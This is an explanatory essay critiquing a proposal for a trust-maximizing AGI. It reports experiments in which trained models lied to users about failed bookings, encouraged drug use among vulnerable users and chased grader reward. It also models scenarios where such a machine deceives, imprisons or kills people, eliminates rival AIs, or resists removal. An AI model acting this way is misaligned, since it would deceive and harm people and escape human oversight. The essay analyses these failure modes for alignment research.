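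The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users included a false belief with their question, and to about 12 when they said they were sad. When three of the models were trained on cold, blunt replies instead, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth and not from retraining itself. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but it is not yet known whether that would preserve both.

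### Training on people's approval

A trust-maximizer would learn from the trust people report or show, so experiments that train models on user approval come closer to the proposal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. The assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

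In another setting, users used the assistant as a therapist, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity stayed about the same. A survey of average trust could also miss this targeting. The rule about clear-minded adults might not help either, because the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the assistant, not drugged or under threat.

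The traveler would discover the lie about the booking at the airport at the latest. A patient trust-maximizer would take the stranded traveler's anger into account, whereas these models learned only from feedback within a short conversation. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps instead of one or two, but the training was unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve. Von Wendt and Kirchner's argument suggests the opposite for lies that people eventually discover. The experiment doesn't settle which is right.

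An AI trained on a good measure of trust could still learn to pursue something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model may learn to please whatever grades it instead of doing what the grading was meant to encourage. The full paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that this is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

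To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed by training them further on made-up documents that said the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. They then counted how often the models did what each side wanted. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Similarly, a trust-maximizer that had learned to aim for high results on its trust survey would seem to care about trust until it found a way to raise the results without increasing trust.

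None of these four studies trained a model to maximize long-run trust. Cheng and colleagues measured people's trust after a single exchange, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for a friendly style, Williams and colleagues trained them for quick approval, and the o3 run was meant to improve capabilities. The studies are good evidence against using short-term ratings as the trust indicator, but much weaker evidence about a machine that expects to be held accountable for its advice for decades.

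### Adding a rule of honesty

The proposal's stricter goal, which adds "while always being honest", would remove the circularity, because the machine would have to be honest even when gaming the measure would score higher. This requires a definition of "honest". A ban on false statements is the easiest definition to write, but a machine can mislead people without making any. It could also announce truthfully that it was about to put oxytocin in the drinking water to make people more trusting.

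Williams and colleagues ran into a milder version of this. When they had another model screen out harmful conversations before training, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking rather than lie to them about bookings. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which isn't a lie and could sometimes be good advice. In a different setting, the assistant learned to leave out the risks of something harmful that the user was considering.

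A broader rule might forbid the machine from causing people to believe anything it considers false. But this rule depends on what the machine believes, and training can distort that too. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason in writing before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. If it does, a model could give harmful advice, believe it is good for the user, and still comply with the rule.

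A workable definition of honesty would be very valuable, but designers could add it to almost any goal, so a machine would not need to maximize trust to be honest. Maximizing trust would still give the machine a reason to find out what people value and to be useful to them.

### Rewarding only warranted trust

The other repair is to reward only warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues point out that checking whether users trust a system isn't enough to show that their trust is warranted, and cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust. They propose measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system is, for instance by handicapping it, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

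For example, suppose patients' trust in a medical AI is 0.8, and testers make its diagnoses much worse. If trust falls to 0.3 after a while, most of it evidently depended on good diagnoses. If trust falls only to 0.75, it must have come mainly from something else, such as a pleasant interface.

This is a sensible research method, but it has problems as a reward for an AGI. Testers would have to give bad advice to people who depend on it. The machine could also raise its score by failing badly whenever it noticed it was being tested, so that trust fell as far as possible. Most importantly, the testers have to know that the handicapped version is less trustworthy, which requires a way to judge trustworthiness that doesn't depend on people's trust.

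If designers have an independent check of trustworthiness, they could reward trustworthiness directly, and it isn't clear what maximizing trust would add. One possible answer is that accurate advice is useless if nobody believes it, so a reward for warranted trust would encourage the machine to explain itself and submit to tests. That would be a benefit, but it would rely on the independent check to do what von Wendt and Kirchner hoped trust itself would do. Such a check is feasible for medical diagnoses, since doctors can eventually find out what was wrong with a patient, but nobody has one for a machine that might run the world.

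Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence available to them. The word "rightly" brings this close to warranted trust, and the reference to evidence means that good intentions nobody can verify are not enough. But this is a standard of conduct rather than a quantity to maximize. A trust-maximizer would gain if ten million more people trusted it, or if people trusted it more than the evidence supports, but neither would help Claude meet the standard. The measurement problem remains, because developers still have to train a model to meet the standard, and the model may learn to please the graders instead.

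## What a trust-maximizer would do with power

Von Wendt and Kirchner expected a trust-maximizing machine to do a great deal of good if its designers found a good measure of trust and it settled on an honest strategy. It would try to make people more trusting in general, since they would then trust it more too. To do so, it could reduce conflict and crime, improve education, fight corruption and disinformation, and strengthen democratic institutions. It would also try to help humanity survive for as long as possible, because every new generation would add to the total amount of trust.

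A trust-maximizer would still protect itself and seek power, as almost any AGI would. "Trust-Maximizing AGI" suggests that an honest one would do so openly. If it wanted more computing power, for example, it might use truthful arguments to convince people that it could then help them more.

Some of these benefits depend on the machine already being honest. Strong law enforcement makes lies more likely to come out, which helps an honest machine and hurts a deceptive one. The 2022 essay notes that the machine could make either strategy, honesty or deception, more likely to succeed. For example, it could make lies more likely to be exposed by funding investigative journalists, or less likely by buying the newspapers they work for.

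The essay's most hopeful scenario is a "trust-based utopia" in which an all-knowing AGI exposes every lie, and people trust each other and the AGI completely. But they would then have little reason to check what the AGI tells them, so they probably wouldn't notice if it started lying.

### Killing everyone, or adding more people

One commenter objected that the machine might win people's trust and then kill them before they could change their minds. This objection fails if the goal is a running total of trust from living people, because anyone the machine killed would stop adding to the total.

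The commenter then asked what would happen if the machine expected trust to fall in the long run. Von Wendt thought this unlikely, since the machine can influence how much people trust it. He added that even if trust fell, the total would keep growing as long as a few people still trusted the machine.

That is correct if the lowest possible score is zero. But suppose designers score distrust as −0.5, and 70% of people distrust the machine while the other 30% trust it at 0.8. The average is then −0.11, so the total falls in every period. If the machine saw no way to win people over, it would get a higher total by killing everyone.

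The commenter also worried that a machine that is still learning could get stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that is better than any small variation on it but much worse than the best one. For example, some game-playing programs learn to pause the game and never resume it. Von Wendt conceded that this could happen to the trust-maximizer and would be tricky to avoid. Deception seems a more likely local optimum than killing, at least if distrust never counts as negative. A lying machine that tries honesty by admitting a few lies will lose trust right away and may conclude that honesty doesn't work. The essay itself says that switching from deception to honesty would be harder than the reverse.

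The machine also has a reason to increase the population, because a larger but less trusting group can produce more total trust. Sixteen billion adults who trust it at 0.5 contribute 8.0 billion units per period, while eight billion who trust it at 0.8 contribute 6.4 billion. The larger population produces the higher total as long as its average trust is above 0.4. The machine might therefore accept crowding and poverty that made people trust it less, if enough people were born to make up for it. Philosophers call a similar problem the repugnant conclusion, which is that if only total well-being matters, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happy one.

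Discounting weakens this incentive, because only adults count and a child takes about eighteen years to become one. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, trust eighteen years from now has about 40% of the weight of trust today. With a factor of 0.8, it has less than 2% of the weight.

### Imprisoning people to protect their descendants

Von Wendt and Kirchner gave the disturbing example of a very patient machine that might imprison everyone to prevent self-destructive wars until it had found a way to colonize other planets. The prisoners would hardly trust it, but later generations might consider the decision far-sighted and even be grateful. In their view, this could be a valid strategy even for an honest machine, which could announce the plan truthfully and then carry it out.

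They suggested discounting future trust to prevent this. Some invented numbers show how that works, and why it may conflict with the case for honesty. Suppose that free people trust the machine at 0.8 but have a 1% chance of going extinct in each period. If d is the discount factor, then

freedom total = 0.8/(1 − 0.99d)

Alternatively, the machine imprisons everyone for twenty periods, during which trust is only 0.1. Trust then returns to 0.8 for good, with no risk of extinction, so

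imprisonment total = [0.1(1 − d²⁰) + 0.8d²⁰]/(1 − d)

Freedom gives the higher total at a discount factor of 0.95 (13.4 against 7.0), but imprisonment does at 0.99 (67.3 against 40.2). The totals are equal at a factor of about 0.978.

So the machine must not be too patient. But in the worked example on honesty and deception, it must not be too impatient either, or it will lie. If a period is equally long in both examples, a designer needs a discount factor that avoids both problems:

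| Exposure chance per period | Honesty is better above | Imprisonment is better above | Safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.978 | 0.91 to 0.978 |
| 1% | 0.966 | 0.978 | 0.966 to 0.978 |
| 0.5% | 0.979 | 0.978 | none |

The conflict between the two requirements matters more than the exact figures, which would shift under other assumptions. The better the machine is at hiding its lies, the more patient it has to be to stay honest, and a more patient machine has more reason to sacrifice the people now alive. A designer would also have to choose the discount factor before knowing how good the machine will become at lying.

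The result also depends on the risk of extinction. If that risk were only 0.1% per period, the discount factor above which imprisonment beats freedom would rise to about 0.993. A capable machine might also have better options than imprisonment. At a discount factor of 0.99, freedom would be the better choice if the machine could reduce the risk below about 0.19% per period in some other way, such as by settling the conflicts that lead to wars. *Trust-Maximizing AGI* expects an honest machine to attempt this.

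Scoring distrust as negative would not be enough to protect the prisoners. Even if each prisoner counted as −0.5 for all twenty periods, imprisonment would still score higher at 0.99, by 56.3 to 40.2.

### Whether everyone could trust the same machine

Another commenter thought a trust-maximizer would split humanity into ideological camps. At first it could make improvements that nearly everyone wants. After that, groups would disagree about what counts as an improvement, and some people might see the machine as an enemy while it benefited others. The commenter considered this more dangerous than an AGI hostile to everyone.

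Von Wendt replied that such a split would go against the goal of maximizing trust in all humans. However, total trust can be high even if it is very unequal. Suppose everyone trusts a neutral machine at 0.5, while half the population trusts a partisan one at 0.95 and the other half at 0.1. The partisan machine scores higher, with an average of 0.525. Von Wendt's reply therefore works only if a machine that treats everybody fairly can earn quite a lot of trust from everyone.

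A designer could make dividing people less attractive by adding up the square roots of people's trust, which gives more weight to gains among people who have little trust. The neutral machine would then score 0.71 per person and the partisan one 0.65. But this would also strengthen the incentive to increase the population, because many people with a little trust would count for more.

Von Wendt thought a machine could win broad trust. His example was his own country, Germany, which he remembered as briefly united after reunification in 1990, with shared democratic values and a bright future. Division has grown since then, and he suspected that social media algorithms that maximize attention were part of the cause. But he argued that division can also shrink. He believed that much of it comes from fears, such as that of losing one's freedom or standard of living, which others exploit by offering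 people someone to blame. A trust-maximizer would have a reason to remove the causes of those fears, and a superintelligent one might succeed where humans have not.

The commenter answered that many East Germans felt cheated by reunification. It merged duplicate jobs, so many East German managers lost status. The commenter saw this as part of a wider problem with positional goods, which are valuable because other people have less of them. Not everyone can have above-average status, however rich or technologically advanced a society becomes. If one group gains status, another loses it and has a new reason for resentment.

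Von Wendt accepted the point about resentment, and thought East Germans had benefited less than they had hoped. But he didn't think happiness was zero-sum, and he believed culture or wisdom could teach people to care less about having more than their neighbors. He also pointed out that people can accept losing if they consider the rules fair. Opposing football teams both want to win, but they accept the rules and, up to a point, trust the referee.

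This seems a good answer as far as trust is concerned. A machine can't give everyone high status, but people with low status may still trust it if they think it treats them fairly. Similarly, people who lose in court may accept the verdict if they think the process was fair.

The commenter agreed that happiness isn't positional, but objected that the world has no universal referee and that imposing one would amount to world dictatorship. Von Wendt conceded this, and said he saw no stable future in which humanity survives alongside an AGI that isn't a dictator or a god. He imagined that a perfect benevolent dictator might restore some of the togetherness of the small tribes in which humans evolved, though he admitted he might be a bit naive. He thought many people would resent the changes at first, but a superintelligence that understood them very well might win them over without force, deception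 or drugs.

Winning people over is hard to distinguish from manipulating them, especially since people in the sycophancy experiments often mistook flattery for objectivity.

### Rival AIs and the benevolent dictator

Von Wendt and Kirchner also wrote that deception can win trust faster than honesty, even if that trust doesn't last. If an honest and a dishonest AGI of about equal power compete for the same resources, the dishonest one might get ahead and use what it has gained to thwart the honest one.

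The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. With a 5% chance of exposure, the deceptive machine has more trust on average for the first seven periods, and the honest one has more from then on. If the deceptive machine takes over the data centers during those seven periods, the honest machine's later lead in trust doesn't help it.

The authors therefore expected an honest trust-maximizer to try to prevent the development of potentially deceptive AGIs, or at least to stay well ahead of them in intelligence and power. They thought this could end with a "benevolent dictator" that effectively ruled the world, though "most people wouldn't mind it".

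In the comments, von Wendt gave another reason to expect a single ruler. He argued that self-improving AGIs would grow exponentially in intelligence, and so would the differences between them. One would soon be far ahead and would switch the others off or change their goals. He compared this to a war between humans and frogs, and called the idea highly speculative.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the leading AI gets far ahead by improving at a faster rate than the others, for example because smarter AIs are better at improving themselves. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. If two AIs both double in ability every year and one starts out 10% ahead, it will still be 10% ahead after ten years. The gap grows in absolute terms, but so does the ability of the AI that is behind.

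A machine that removes all its rivals to protect its honest strategy could also lose its reason to be honest. Other AIs of similar ability may be the only ones able to notice when it lies. Without them, the chance of its being caught falls, possibly below the level at which honesty earns the most trust.

Even if the dictator stayed honest, people's trust in it would not be consent to its rule. A patient can trust a surgeon completely and still refuse an operation, and the surgeon has to accept that. Someone who "wouldn't mind" being ruled by a machine has not necessarily agreed to it, and may be unable to end the arrangement later. The football referee is different because the league can appoint another one.

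A trust-maximizer would have a reason to resist removal if it expected to regain people's trust later, just as it might imprison people whose descendants would be grateful. Designers could add a rule that it must step down if it loses a vote. Like the rule of honesty, this would be a limit on how the machine may pursue trust rather than part of the goal itself.

AI leaders argued about a similar handover in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees favored giving superintelligent AI authority in many cases. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency.

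### Von Wendt's views since 2022

Misplaced trust in an AI is a theme of the novel *VIRTUA* (Olsberg, 2023), which von Wendt published under his pen name. A psychologist joins a Berlin company racing to build the first AGI, where some people doubt that management is right to trust its AI, Virtua. Emotional manipulation by an AI is important to the story.

When a reader objected that the book's most sensible characters call alignment unsolvable, von Wendt said he had made the book pessimistic on purpose. He was "deeply skeptical" that anyone could make an uncontrollable AI provably beneficial, even in theory, though he did not say it was impossible. He thought not building such an AI would be a much easier way to avoid a catastrophe, at least in the short term. In his essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, he goes further and hypothesizes that provably aligning a self-improving AGI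 with human values is impossible in theory and in practice.

The essay instead recommends powerful narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. Von Wendt made the same case in a 2024 interview in a German journal on technology assessment (Heil and von Wendt 2024). His favorite example was AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and has greatly helped medical research. He saw no danger of such a system developing instrumental goals and getting out of control, and thought specialized AIs could solve almost all scientific and social problems. He supported a moratorium on more advanced general AI, at least until people understand it better and know how to control it.

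Von Wendt also said in the interview that for almost any goal someone named, he could describe an extreme solution that would destroy humanity's future. The plan to imprison everyone comes fairly close to such a solution for the goal of trust, though he was not talking about trust.

In a 2025 post on LessWrong, von Wendt compared AI alignment with his love for his three sons. He wrote that he doesn't know their goals, but he cares about their well-being and wants them to be independent of him. Today's AIs, in contrast, he described as "trained to be liked, but are unable to love". He argued that training an AI only on its behavior is extremely unlikely to produce one that truly cares about people rather than just acting as if it does.

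This is a problem for the trust-maximizer too, because wanting someone's trust is different from caring about them. A good parent will sometimes lose a teenager's trust to keep the teenager safe, and is glad when a grown child needs less help. A trust-maximizer would accept a loss of trust only if it expected to gain more trust elsewhere or later, and might prefer that people kept needing it. Von Wendt wrote in the 2022 comments that trust in an AGI might really be justified if people could somehow make it love them as a mother loves her children.

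He wrote in 2025 that he had no idea how to build such an AI, and that even one that loved people would have to settle conflicts between them. He strongly opposes developing any AGI until someone has a proven solution.
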